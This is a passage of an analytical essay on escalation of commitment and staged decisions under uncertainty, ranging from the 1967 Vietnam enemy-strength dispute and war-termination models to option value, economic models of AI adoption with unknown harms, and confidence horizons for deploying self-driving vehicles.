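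In real firms, bad projects do survive their reviews. Schmidt's *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process* describes companies that carry new products past one review point after another despite poor forecasts, only for the products to fail on the market at a much higher cost. Escalation is one explanation, but a manager may also know that a product is failing and have good personal reasons to keep it alive.

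### The count of enemy forces in Vietnam, 1967

In the German case the count of enemy forces changed without changing the conclusion, but in Vietnam the argument was over whether to change the count at all. The United States had nearly half a million troops there by the end of 1967. Its strategy was attrition. It hoped to kill or capture enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, so the size of the enemy force was a measure of progress. The official count came from the command fighting the war, the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), under General William Westmoreland.

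Harold Ford recounts the dispute in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* (1998), the CIA's own history. In 1966 a CIA analyst named Sam Adams concluded from captured documents that MACV's records badly undercounted the irregular forces. When the intelligence agencies drafted a joint estimate in the summer of 1967, the CIA argued for a total near 500,000, while MACV wanted one below 300,000.

The self-defence forces accounted for most of the gap. They were villagers, including women, teenagers and old men, who served part-time guarding their hamlets and helping lay mines and booby traps. Counting them would have added about 120,000 people.

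MACV had a serious case for leaving them out. Few had proper weapons, they rarely left their villages, and they could not take part in an offensive, so adding them to the regular troops would exaggerate what the enemy could do. Nobody had a reliable count of them either. And since they had been there all along, including them would make the enemy seem to have grown when only the counting method had changed.

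But in August 1967 General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, gave another reason in a cable to Washington. Including these forces, he wrote, would produce a total of 420,000 to 431,000, in sharp contrast to the 299,000 given to the press. The command had been "projecting an image of success", and reporters would draw the wrong conclusion. He may well have been right about the reporters, but their likely reaction was not evidence of how many people were laying mines.

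The CIA held that an estimate of enemy strength should include people who killed American soldiers. Leaving them out could also distort attrition calculations, because whenever troops killed a village militiaman and reported an enemy dead, their report lowered a total that had never included him.

In September the CIA accepted a compromise largely on MACV's terms. George Carver, the CIA director's adviser on Vietnam, agreed to it a few days after cabling from Saigon that MACV seemed to be under orders not to estimate enemy strength above 300,000. The estimate issued in November put the enemy's military forces at 223,000 to 248,000, listed political workers separately and gave no number for the self-defence forces. A reader who compared the new military figure with the old total of 299,000 could easily have concluded that the enemy was shrinking.

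At the end of January 1968, during the Tet holiday, communist forces attacked Saigon and most of South Vietnam's provincial capitals almost at once. Westmoreland had told an American audience the previous November that the end was beginning to come into view. The CIA reopened the argument over enemy strength and again pressed for a much higher total.

Tet only partly supports the critics. The attackers came mainly from regular units and guerrillas, which the November estimate had counted, and the village militia did little of the fighting in the assault. MACV's defenders can therefore say that the people it excluded were not an offensive force, as it had claimed. The attackers also suffered terrible losses, and the popular uprising they hoped for did not happen. Tet discredited the belief that an enemy worn down by attrition could no longer mount a nationwide attack. A higher count might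 have weakened that belief, but would not have been enough by itself to overturn it. Ford describes how CIA analysts in Saigon warned in late 1967 of a major offensive, and how their own headquarters doubted them even though it had argued for the higher numbers.

No court ever settled whether MACV had acted dishonestly. Westmoreland sued CBS over a 1982 documentary that accused him of a conspiracy, but withdrew the case in 1985 before the jury could decide. Leaving the militia out of a count of soldiers was a defensible choice of definition, but if Carver read the position correctly, there was no good defense for agreeing on a ceiling before looking at the evidence.

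### Gambling for resurrection

Leaders can also know exactly how badly a war is going and still have reason to continue. The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke analysed this in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994). Voters can't see most of what a leader knows, so they judge by results. A leader who expects to lose office for ending a war without victory has little more to lose by fighting on, and winning, though unlikely, might keep him in office.

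Suppose that settling now would cost the country 20. Fighting on brings a victory worth 10 with probability p, and otherwise a defeat that costs 60. The country does better by fighting on only if

10p − 60(1 − p) > −20

which means that p must be above 4/7, or about 0.57. The leader will keep office after a victory and lose it after a settlement or a defeat. If he cares only about office, he fights on whenever p is above zero.

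If bad news cuts the chance of victory from 0.6 to 0.1, the country should change course, because fighting on would bring an average loss of 53, compared with 20 for changing course. But the leader's own best choice stays the same, and more intelligence would not change it, because he already has the chance of victory right.

If voters let a leader who settled keep office four times in seven, he would stop fighting at exactly the point where the country would want him to. But a leader who knows he can survive a failed war also has less reason to avoid starting one. The central trade-off in Downs and Rocke's argument is that the threat of dismissal that restrains a reckless leader before a war also gives him a reason to prolong it later.

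From outside, a leader who is gambling looks much like one who is fooling himself. Both explanations fit Weisiger's finding that vulnerable leaders made fewer concessions, as well as the link between escalation and agency problems. Historians can sometimes tell them apart from private records. If Halder had been gambling, one would expect him to write gloomily in his diary and sound confident at Orsha. But his diary was confident too, apart from moments of doubt like the one on 11 August, so he was probably deceiving himself first. He may have edited out other doubts, but a general hoping to look wise after the war would more likely have added some.

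### Which remedies work

A leader who misjudges the opponent needs a better estimate, but one who is knowingly gambling needs different incentives or someone else with the authority to stop him. The same remedy can therefore work well in one organisation and do nothing in another.

#### Separating the estimator from the planner

The German army's eastern intelligence division belonged to the same General Staff that planned the invasion, and Halder drew his first ideas for the campaign from a briefing by the division's chief. MACV was responsible for counting the same enemy forces it was supposed to be wearing down. In both cases, a higher count would have reflected badly on the estimator's own work.

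An independent estimator can at least maintain a second estimate, as the CIA did for several months in 1967. But the agencies had to publish one agreed estimate, and the pressure to agree led them to drop the disputed forces from the total. The President would have learned more if they had printed both totals, with a sentence on what each included.

Independence also doesn't make an estimate more accurate if the estimator has poor information. In early November 1950 the CIA's count of Chinese troops in Korea was even further below the truth than MacArthur's. American analysts who studied German supply problems in the winter of 1941–42 had no stake in the German plan, but they had so little information that they reconstructed the campaign partly from the New York Times. They assumed that the Germans had replaced most of their losses, and their supply totals were four to five times too high.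 Their conclusion that transport problems might delay or weaken the German offensives of 1942 was better than their numbers. Separating estimators from planners is probably worth doing, but only if the estimators still see everything the planners see.

#### A new decision-maker at the gate

Changing the decision-maker has some of the best evidence of any remedy, from real organisations as well as experiments. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) examined decisions on commercial loans and found that changing the person in charge of a loan reduced escalation, as did closer monitoring. In the experiments with executives and failing products, bringing in a new decision-maker worked slightly better than any other remedy.

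The bank study also found that some lenders resisted downgrading a borrower's risk when a downgrade would have brought the bank's intervention, and that they escalated their commitment to those borrowers. People who would lose control of a project by reporting bad news have a reason not to report it. An organisation can reduce this problem by tying the handover to something the person in charge does not report, such as a fixed date or a measurement by another office.

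Clark Clifford became the American defense secretary a month after Tet began and had to review a military request for some 206,000 more troops. By his own account, he asked the generals how many men would be enough and how long victory would take, and got no satisfactory answer. He turned against the request. Tet had shaken many others in Washington by then, so we cannot tell how much having a new secretary contributed.

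Replacing a leader helps only if the newcomer had no part in making the plan. In December 1941 Hitler dismissed the army's commander-in-chief and took over the job himself, which left the plan's chief author in charge. A newcomer may also cancel a sound project early because a predecessor can be blamed for the failure, and none of these results shows how often that happens.

#### Outside review

Orsha was a kind of review, and the reviewers were right. They knew the state of their trucks and divisions far better than Halder did, and they got him to give up his map, but they had no power to stop the attack. Companies whose products pass repeated reviews with bad forecasts appear to have a similar problem. The bank's monitoring shows that review can reduce escalation but also lead people to hide risk.

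A reviewer therefore needs access to figures that the planners did not prepare, and the power to delay the next stage. A reviewer who can only advise can improve a leader's estimate but can't do much about a leader who is gambling.

#### Limits set in advance

Limits set at launch came a close second in the product experiments. If the German staff had also written down a limit in June 1941, saying that a Soviet army still fighting in October would prove the plan wrong, nobody could have claimed in November to have expected the resistance to last that long.

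Hitler came close to setting such a limit in July 1940, when he said that the campaign made sense only as a single blow and that a halt in winter might be dangerous. But no order specified what to do if the blow failed. An order might not have helped much, because he could have cancelled it. A limit can restrain a gambling leader only if the leader needs someone else's consent to waive it. Parliaments can impose such a limit by voting money for one stage of a war at a time, and a company's board can do so by holding back the next stage's budget until someone other than the project's manager has checked the results.

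## Choosing to continue, pause, withdraw or escalate

A parliament that funds one stage at a time still has to decide when to fund the next. To do so, it needs to know how much it values success, the remaining cost, and the chance of success against each kind of opponent, as well as the revised probability that the opponent is strong.

Suppose that success against the weak-or-strong opponent is worth 100 and that finishing the campaign will cost 40 more. The chance of success is 0.9 if the opponent is weak and 0.2 if it is strong. With p as the probability that it is strong, continuing is worth

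100 × (0.9(1 − p) + 0.2p) − 40 = 50 − 70p

Withdrawing is worth 0, assuming for now that leaving causes no losses. At the prior of 0.2, continuing is worth +36. After the missed deadline, p is 0.5 and continuing is worth +15, so the planner should continue even though the estimate was too low. After a second, independent surprise, p is 0.8 and continuing is worth −6, so the planner should withdraw. These values exclude anything the campaign has already lost or spent.

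The value of 100 assigned to victory is the hardest number to defend, since it puts lives, territory and money on one scale. Two ministers can agree that p is 0.5 and still disagree about the war because one of them thinks victory is worth only 60.

### The break-even probability

The expected value of continuing, 50 − 70p, falls to zero when p is about 0.71, or odds of 2.5 to 1. The planner started at odds of 1 to 4, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by 10 to reach that point.

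Wald's sequential test would not stop until the ratio reached 18. That limit depends only on the chosen error rates, so it would be the same whatever the campaign still had to cost. The break-even ratio depends heavily on that cost:

| Cost of finishing | Break-even P(strong) | Likelihood ratio needed from a prior of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | no ratio is enough |
| 30 | 0.86 | 24 |
| 40 | 0.71 | 10 |
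| 50 | 0.57 | 5.3 |
| 60 | 0.43 | 3 |

The ratio needed to stop also depends on the prior. A planner who began at 0.05 would need a ratio of 47.5 to stop at a cost of 40. A planner who knows the stakes should use them rather than error rates, which make more sense for an intelligence office that classifies many opponents and doesn't know what its customers will do with each verdict.

The break-even ratio is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it. If the chance of beating a strong opponent were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the planner would need a ratio of 20 rather than 10. So it is worth checking how far each estimate could move before the choice changes.

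### What a pause is worth

The value of information is the gain in expected outcome from learning something before choosing. Suppose the planner, at p = 0.5, can pause and wait for one more signal as informative as the missed deadline. Half the time the signal will be bad, p will rise to 0.8, and the planner will withdraw for an outcome of 0. The other half it will be good, p will fall to 0.2, and continuing will be worth 36. Pausing is therefore worth 18 on average, compared with 15 for continuing at once, so the planner should give up at most 3 for the pause. The whole gain comes from withdrawing after a bad signal, which avoids an expected loss of 6.

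The same signal is worth different amounts at other probabilities:

| P(strong) before the signal | Best choice without it | Value of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Continue | 0 |
| 0.50 | Continue | 3 |
| 0.71 | Either | 8.6 |
| 0.80 | Withdraw | 4.8 |
| 0.95 | Withdraw | 0 |

If p starts at 0.2, even bad news would raise it only to 0.5, and the planner would still continue. The signal can change the choice only if p starts between about 0.38 and 0.91, so it is not worth acquiring outside that range. A staff that wants more intelligence should be able to say which report would make it stop.

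At p = 0.5, no source could be worth more than 10. A spy who knew the opponent's strength would let the planner win 50 against a weak opponent and avoid a strong one, for an average of 25 instead of the 15 expected without the spy.

A planner should be more willing to pause if a second pause is possible. After bad news from the first pause, p is 0.8, and another signal is worth 4.8. If each pause lowers the payoff by 3.2, a single pause isn't worthwhile, but a pause with the option of a second gives an average net gain of 0.6.

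### Delay, withdrawal and escalation

If what the planner learns during a pause is worth 3, the pause is worthwhile only if it uses less than 3 in supplies. The opponent can also use the time to dig in, and if that lowers the planner's chance of success by six percentage points against either kind of opponent, the gain of 3 disappears. Russian positions north of Kyiv worsened week by week in 2022, so the Russians would have had to learn a great deal from a pause there to justify it.

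Now suppose leaving means a loss of 10, from abandoned equipment and allies' reduced trust. At p = 0.8, continuing is worth −6, which is better than −10, so the planner should continue. The break-even probability rises to 0.86 and the ratio needed rises to 24. The pause at 0.5 now has no value, because the planner would continue after either answer.

But this calculation leaves out that a planner who stays and fails will probably have to withdraw anyway. At p = 0.8 the chance of failure is 0.66, so continuing also carries an expected withdrawal loss of 6.6. That lowers its value to −12.6, which makes withdrawing the better choice again. With this loss included, the break-even point falls from 0.86 to 0.77. George Ball made a similar argument in 1965, when he warned that a bigger war in Vietnam would probably end in humiliation anyway.

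Escalation means sending a larger force. Say it raises the chance of success to 0.95 against a weak opponent and 0.6 against a strong one. It costs 10 more, and because more troops are at risk, a defeat costs a further 30 or a further 60. With withdrawal free again, the choices are worth:

| P(strong) | Withdraw | Continue | Escalate (defeat costs 30 more) | Escalate (defeat costs 60 more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
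| 0.2 | 0 | 36 | 34.4 | 30.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 15 | 20.8 | 14.0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −6 | 7.1 | −2.8 |

If the loss from defeat is 30 greater, the planner should escalate at 0.5 and 0.8, so finding a stronger opponent can be a good reason to send more men. If the loss is 60 greater, escalation is best only between 0.57 and 0.75. A leader gambling to stay in office would escalate in every row, because escalation always raises the chance of winning.

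The 0.6 is the number to distrust here, because it comes from the same staff, and often from the same model of the opponent, that has just proved wrong. If the larger force raises the chance of success against a strong opponent only to 0.4, escalating at 0.8 loses 13.7 even with the smaller defeat cost. Against an opponent who gets new troops every night, the larger force may barely raise the chance.

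### Choices that nobody can undo

Economists worked out the value of keeping a choice open while studying wild land. Suppose a government can flood a valley for a reservoir this year or decide next year, and the flooding can't be undone. The reservoir would bring 10 in the first year and 100 over later years. The wild valley is equally likely to be worth 20 or 160, and a survey will reveal which by next year.

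- Flooding now brings 110.
- Never flooding brings 90 on average.
- Waiting for the survey brings 100 if the valley is worth little and 160 if it is worth a lot, for an average of 130.

A government that compares only flooding now with never flooding will flood, and will be 20 worse off than if it had waited. The case for waiting depends on flooding being irreversible. If the government could drain the reservoir and recover the valley at no cost, it should flood at once, collect the first year's 10 and reconsider after the survey, for a total of 140.

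Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made this argument for land, and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. Economists call the extra worth of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. In the valley, waiting a year is worth 130 with a survey and 100 without one, so the quasi-option value is 30. The government's overall gain from the survey is only 20, because without one it would have flooded the valley at once for 110. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that the two quantities are distinct in general, and that some of the results change when a government can develop part of the land rather than all or none of it.

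Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment under uncertainty applied a related idea to business. A firm that builds a factory now gives up the option of building it later with better information. The value of that option is part of the factory's cost, so a project that only covers its other costs is not worth starting today. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two ideas relate.

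Option value is a reason to choose whichever course leaves the others available, which is not always the cautious one. In a war, that course may be holding on, because an army that evacuates a bridgehead may never get it back. By contrast, the Germans outside Moscow kept attacking until they could no longer retreat safely.

### Paying for one stage at a time

At p = 0.8 the planner should refuse to spend 40 on finishing the campaign. But suppose the planner can spend 5 on a first stage that yields one more signal, and then decide about the other 35. The news is good 32% of the time. The probability then falls back to 0.5, and finishing is worth 55 − 35 = 20. Otherwise the planner stops. On average the offer is worth

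0.32 × 20 − 5 = +1.4

It can be right to start a project even when present evidence would not justify finishing it. Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman analysed this in 1981 for research and exploration, where costs come in stages, the benefit comes only at the end, and the sponsor can stop between stages.

A first stage costing 10 would be too expensive, because the sponsor would lose 2 on average. The most it should cost is about 7. That is more than the 4.8 a pure pause is worth at the same probability, because a first stage also completes part of the project. Early stages should therefore cost little and let the sponsor learn a lot. If a project manager puts the easy, visible work first and leaves the doubtful part for later, the gates are nearly useless, since the sponsor will have spent most of the money before learning anything. Deciding the size of a stage in which failure could be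 catastrophic is a separate problem.

### When past spending matters

Past spending is not itself an input to the rule, but it can change the inputs. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that in a broad range of situations people are rational to consider past spending because of the information it carries, concern for their reputation, and limits on their money and time.

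The simplest reason to continue is that earlier work lowers the cost of finishing, so a firm with a part-built plant could be right to complete a project it would no longer start.

Animals often defend older offspring more fiercely than younger ones, and biologists disagreed about why. Robert Trivers's theory implied that parents were responding to what they had already invested. Dawkins and Carlisle replied in 1976 that older offspring are the better investment because they need less further care. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an online essay, describes an experiment with mice that separates the two explanations. Some mothers raised eight pups for eight days, and the experimenters removed four a few hours before putting a strange male in the cage. Those mothers fought him no harder than mothers who had only ever had four, while mothers who still had eight fought harder.

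Past spending can also indicate how close a project is to completion. The essay quotes a 2007 working paper by McAfee and colleagues on a project that needs an unknown amount of money. They show that past spending is irrelevant only if the hazard, the chance that the next unit of spending completes the job, never changes. The hazard stays constant when someone rolls a die until it shows a six. But when someone searches ten rooms for a key that is certainly in one of them, the chance of finding it in the next room rises from one in ten at the start to one in two after eight empty rooms.

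In a siege, the hazard, meaning the chance that a town which has held out so far surrenders in the next week, tends to fall. Suppose a weak town has a 50% chance of surrendering in any given week, a strong town has a 5% chance, and the prior probability that the town is strong is 20%. The chance of surrender in the first week is 41%. After three weeks without a surrender, the chance for the fourth week is 22%, because the town is now probably strong. A commander who says "we have come too far to stop" is reasoning as if the chance of success rose with each failure, as it does in the search for the key.

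According to the working paper, a large loss can show that results vary more widely than anyone thought, and wide variation is useful to an investor who can stop after bad results and continue after good ones. This reasoning is sound up to a point, but people could use it to excuse almost any disaster, so I would want the sponsor to say which good result is now more likely.

A long effort can also make withdrawing more harmful to a state's reputation. That counts against withdrawing, but it is a forecast of how other people will react and needs evidence like any other forecast.

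A firm with limited money should sometimes finish a product that it would not choose if it could start again. A firm that had 100 and spent 50 on one product can finish it for 40, but can no longer afford a better product that costs 70. Limited time has the same effect on a minister with one year left in office, who has little time for a new project to produce enough benefit to justify starting it.

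*Mnemonomics*, a 2011 paper in an economics journal, proposes that the sunk-cost bias is a makeshift for people who cannot keep every reason in mind. Someone who has forgotten why a project looked promising can still infer from a large early investment that the reasons were good. An organisation that wrote down its reasons before the first stage can look them up instead.

All of these considerations are easy to count twice. If the planner has already raised P(strong) because the siege dragged on, treating the siege's length as a separate factor in the decision counts it again. The same is true of reputation if the 10 already includes it.

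### Adopting a technology whose harms are unknown

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives asked AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The economist Daron Acemoglu was among them, according to Business & Finance. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models when slow adoption is best.

Their economy has many sectors, each of which can stay with an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back, and they will suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Every year without a disaster makes one less probable. Before any disaster, a sector should switch when

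gain this year > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

where μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ the yearly rate at which a disaster would then arrive, and η the chance of being unable to switch back. The loss covers all future years.

For an illustration they start μ at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to cover lesser harms. A disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average. Half the sectors cannot switch back, and damage runs from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Their formula then gives these shares of sectors that should have switched:

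| Year | Probability of the disastrous kind | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |

After the first couple of decades, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly than a slower-improving one, for two reasons. Damage grows with capability, so the faster-improving technology does more harm if it goes bad. And when most of the benefit lies far in the future, a delay of a few years gives up little of it. Where damage is small compared with output, faster improvement instead calls for faster adoption.

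Firms left to themselves would switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. In one case that Acemoglu and Lensman plot, a firm's use could do damage worth four times its output, but the firm bears only half of that damage. With the slower-improving technology, it would switch in about year 29, whereas society would prefer year 40. A tax equal to the expected damage to others would correct this. A cruder remedy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

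*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) reaches a different conclusion with a model of only two periods. Full use brings a benefit b in each period and, with probability μ, does harm d, which is larger than b. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, so learning requires some use.

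If society can abandon the technology after bad news, full adoption at the start is best whenever

μ ≤ (1 + w)b / (d + wb)

where w is the weight on the second period. (The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own expression for the expected value gives a plus.) Take b = 10, d = 30 and w = 0.9. Without learning, society should adopt only if μ is below 0.33. With learning, the limit is 0.49. At μ = 0.4 the first period loses 2 on average, but it shows whether the technology is safe, and the right to continue if it is safe is worth 5.4.

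Gans contrasts this with what he calls lab learning, in which evidence arrives whether or not anybody uses the technology. With the same numbers, and a laboratory that has an even chance of detecting real harm in the first period, the best first-period adoption is:

| | μ = 0.30 | μ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 100% | 0% |
| Learning through use, reversible | 100% | 100% |
| Learning through use, irreversible | 59% | 46% |
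| Lab learning, reversible | 100% | 0% |
| Lab learning, irreversible | 0% | 0% |

The disagreement is about whether society can learn about the harm without using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it can, which they say is for simplicity. They argue that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread, and they leave learning from early adoption as an open question. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, finds the same assumption in Arrow and Fisher's original argument and calls it "independent learning". It also holds in the valley example, where the survey arrived whether or not the government flooded any land.

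Irreversibility also matters, but it separates them less clearly. When society learns through use and cannot go back, Gans also finds partial adoption optimal. An optimist should use the technology less than they would without learning, and a moderate pessimist should use it more.

Neither assumption can be right for every harm. Laboratories have long tested drugs and building materials before sale. Gans doubts that they could do as well where people change their behaviour in response to a technology, as students may when a machine can write their essays. The quality of the laboratory matters too. In the example at μ = 0.4, full use is worth a total of 3.4 if society can reverse it, and waiting for the laboratory is worth more once its chance of detecting real harm exceeds about 72%. So anyone who wants a pause should say which tests will run during it, and anyone who wants fast adoption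 should explain how society would reverse it.

MacArthur's claim that only an offensive could measure the Chinese army's strength was a poor argument for attacking. Prisoners and villagers were already supplying evidence, and an army strung out across North Korea could not easily withdraw from an attack. Even if attacking had been the only way to learn the enemy's strength, the difficulty of withdrawing would have favoured a limited attack over a general one.

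Some harms appear only after both wide use and enough time. A drug that injures one patient in a thousand after two years will look safe in a small trial of any length and in a large trial that lasts a month. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model learning from use and learning over time together, for a technology that nobody can scale back. The firm in their model knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks than society is.

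They show that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the firm may have scaled up by each date, with later caps depending on the evidence by then. The firm may go slower without penalty. If it does, it has either seen something worrying or wants to keep the option of staying small, and society gains on average in either case. Under their assumptions, this is also the only policy with that guarantee that a regulator would still want to carry out when the time came. This matters because a firm will discount a limit it expects the regulator to drop. To set the cap, the regulator has to work out how fast it would scale up if it ran the technology itself. That requires estimates of benefit, harm and the speed of learning, which Acemoglu and Lensman warn are still hugely uncertain for AI.

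## Deciding how large the next stage may be

Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap on a rollout requires estimates of benefit and harm that nobody has for a new technology. A planner can set a rougher limit using only the chance that the system is free of dangerous faults and a count of how often people have used it without an accident. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) works out such a rule for self-driving vehicles.

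It is difficult to prove that a vehicle is safe enough for its whole life. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car kills no more people per mile than the average American driver, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A developer who already had 90% confidence that the car was a hundred times safer than that standard would still need 69 million such miles. A more modest question is how much further the vehicles can go before the risk of an accident exceeds an agreed level.

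### What a clean record supports

Suppose a mine buys self-driving trucks. With probability p the trucks have no dangerous fault and will never cause an accident. Otherwise every trip has the same unknown chance q of causing one. Faulty trucks complete T trips without an accident with probability x = (1 − q)^T, and those trips plus kT more with probability x^(k+1).

After T trips without an accident, the probability of kT more is the probability of the whole clean run divided by the probability of the part that has already happened:

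P(kT more without an accident) = (p + (1 − p)x^(k+1)) / (p + (1 − p)x)

Because q is unknown, x is too, so the planner takes the lowest value that the formula gives for any x between 0 and 1. In this approach, called conservative Bayesian inference, the planner states only the part of the prior that the evidence can support, here p, and assumes the worst about the rest.

With p = 0.9 and k = 5, the formula gives:

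| Chance that faulty trucks would have a clean record so far (x) | Chance that the trucks are faulty, given the clean record | Chance that faulty trucks have an accident in the next 5T trips | Chance of no accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.1% | almost 100% | 0.989 |
| 0.50 | 5.3% | 97% | 0.949 |
| 0.69 | 7.1% | 84% | 0.940 |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 23% | 0.978 |

If faulty trucks crash often, the clean record has nearly ruled them out. If they hardly ever crash, they will probably get through the next stage too. The worst case is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to show up soon. For a record of 1,000 trips, x = 0.69 means that faulty trucks crash about once in 2,700 trips.

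Spreading the probability over many accident rates instead of choosing one can't make the answer worse, because the numerator is at least 0.94 times the denominator at every x, and averaging both over any mixture of rates preserves that bound.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that a seemingly cautious assumption of a very high accident rate can produce an optimistic forecast. If the planner assumes that faulty trucks have a 50% chance of crashing on each trip, ten clean trips raise the probability that the trucks are sound from 0.9 to 0.9999. The planner therefore has to look for the worst-case accident rate after seeing the record.

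### The confidence horizon

The confidence horizon is the amount of future operation for which past safe operation supports a stated confidence of no accident. With p = 0.92 and a required confidence of 95%, it is five times past operation. It depends heavily on both numbers, as these values from Bishop and colleagues show:

| Horizon as a multiple of past operation (k) | p needed for 90% confidence | p needed for 95% | p needed for 99% |
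|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

If an accident would be catastrophic and the planner wants 99% confidence, a prior confidence of p = 0.92 supports a next stage only about 0.4 times as large as all past operation. A planner who has almost no prior confidence and wants 90% confidence can still justify a next stage one twenty-fifth as large as all past operation.

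For a fixed fleet, five times past operation is also five times the elapsed time. A growing fleet uses up the horizon faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, because both the number of vehicles and their time on the road increase. Total operation reaches k + 1 times its present level when

(t + h)² = (k + 1)t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t

where t is the time since production began and h is the horizon in calendar time. With k = 5, h is about 1.45t. After a year of steady growth without an accident, the owner has 95% confidence for roughly the next year and a half.

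The horizon can shrink sharply when production starts. In one of their examples, five vehicles run for 24 months, which gives 120 vehicle-months of experience and a horizon of 600 vehicle-months. Five vehicles would take ten years to use that up. If the factory then adds 10 vehicles a month, the old vehicles use 50 vehicle-months in the next ten months and the new ones use 550, so the horizon drops from ten years to ten months. If the factory instead adds 3 a month for the first year and 10 a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. An owner who needs a year to investigate problems and recall vehicles could accept the second plan but not the first.

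Later expansions also shorten the horizon. After five years of steady production it is 7.2 years, and opening a second identical factory cuts it to 5.8.

The rule limits the risk of each stage, but it doesn't fix a fault in the trucks. If the trucks are faulty and the owner keeps running them, an accident will eventually happen, so at p = 0.92 the lifetime risk may be as high as 8% however small the stages are. Small stages still help because fewer trucks have the fault when it appears and the owner can use the time to look for it in other ways.

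### Where the prior comes from

At long horizons, the answer depends almost entirely on the prior. To have 95% confidence in operation a hundred times as long as in the past, the planner needs a prior of p = 0.95.

A developer can base p on earlier sound products from the same process, or on the share of faults that its checks usually catch. Strigini and Povyakalo concede that both arguments are shaky, because even a product with a long clean record may have a fault. Careful teams have also been badly wrong. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the control system of the first Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it.

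Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show that a small doubt can account for most of the estimated risk. Suppose regulators are 99% sure that a new aircraft has at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flights, and that the rate is one in a thousand if they are wrong. The 1% doubt alone adds 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, to the estimated failure rate, which is ten thousand times the claimed rate. Proving an even lower rate with the same 99% confidence would barely change this. During the first stages, looking for mistakes in the safety argument is therefore probably more useful than trying to prove a lower failure rate.

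Hardly anyone would believe that a complex system that relies on machine learning has no dangerous faults. The planner can instead let p be the probability that the accident rate is below some very small number. For road cars, Bishop and colleagues take 80% confidence in a rate below one accident in 100 million kilometres and require 90% confidence of no accident, which gives k = 3. A developer could run one test car for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine cars for a month. Those 13 vehicle-months support another 39, or 4.3 months with nine cars. The approximation, which treats the very low accident rate as zero, works only while the total distance is short, because even a car that met the target would have accidents over billions of kilometres.

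### Accepting more doubt at launch

Bishop and colleagues set the acceptable risk first, then limit the size of the stage to stay within it. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, would allow a launch with more uncertainty if strict monitoring follows. They think waiting for proof is circular, because only large-scale use can show how safe the cars are, but nobody can justify large-scale use without knowing that.

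They imagine a developer who drives 10 million test miles and records 100 million miles of road data for its simulations. If a particular hazard occurs once in 100 million miles on average, there is a 37% chance that the recorded data don't contain it and a 90% chance that it never comes up in the test drives. There may be many such hazards, and together they could cause more deaths than human drivers do.

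Koopman and Wagner still require evidence that the car will probably be safe enough, along with sound engineering and an organisation that takes safety seriously. They warn that a plan to fix bugs in later updates doesn't justify lowering the initial standard. After launch, the developer has to investigate near misses instead of waiting for several fatal crashes. If near misses are much more common than crashes, the developer can learn from them before many people get hurt.

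Accepting more doubt in exchange for a faster response is reasonable when near misses are frequent and someone acts on them quickly. But Koopman and Wagner don't say how much extra doubt a given speed of response would justify, so a developer in a hurry could cite them to support almost any launch. A horizon would limit this exchange. Bishop and colleagues let the planner count near misses as accidents, and a near miss would then halt the expansion before anyone was hurt.

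The two approaches conflict over repairs. Koopman and Wagner rely on the developer to change the car after a near miss, while the horizon is calculated for an unchanged car. A repair usually helps, but Bishop and colleagues caution that it may not when the system uses machine learning.

### When the record is misleading

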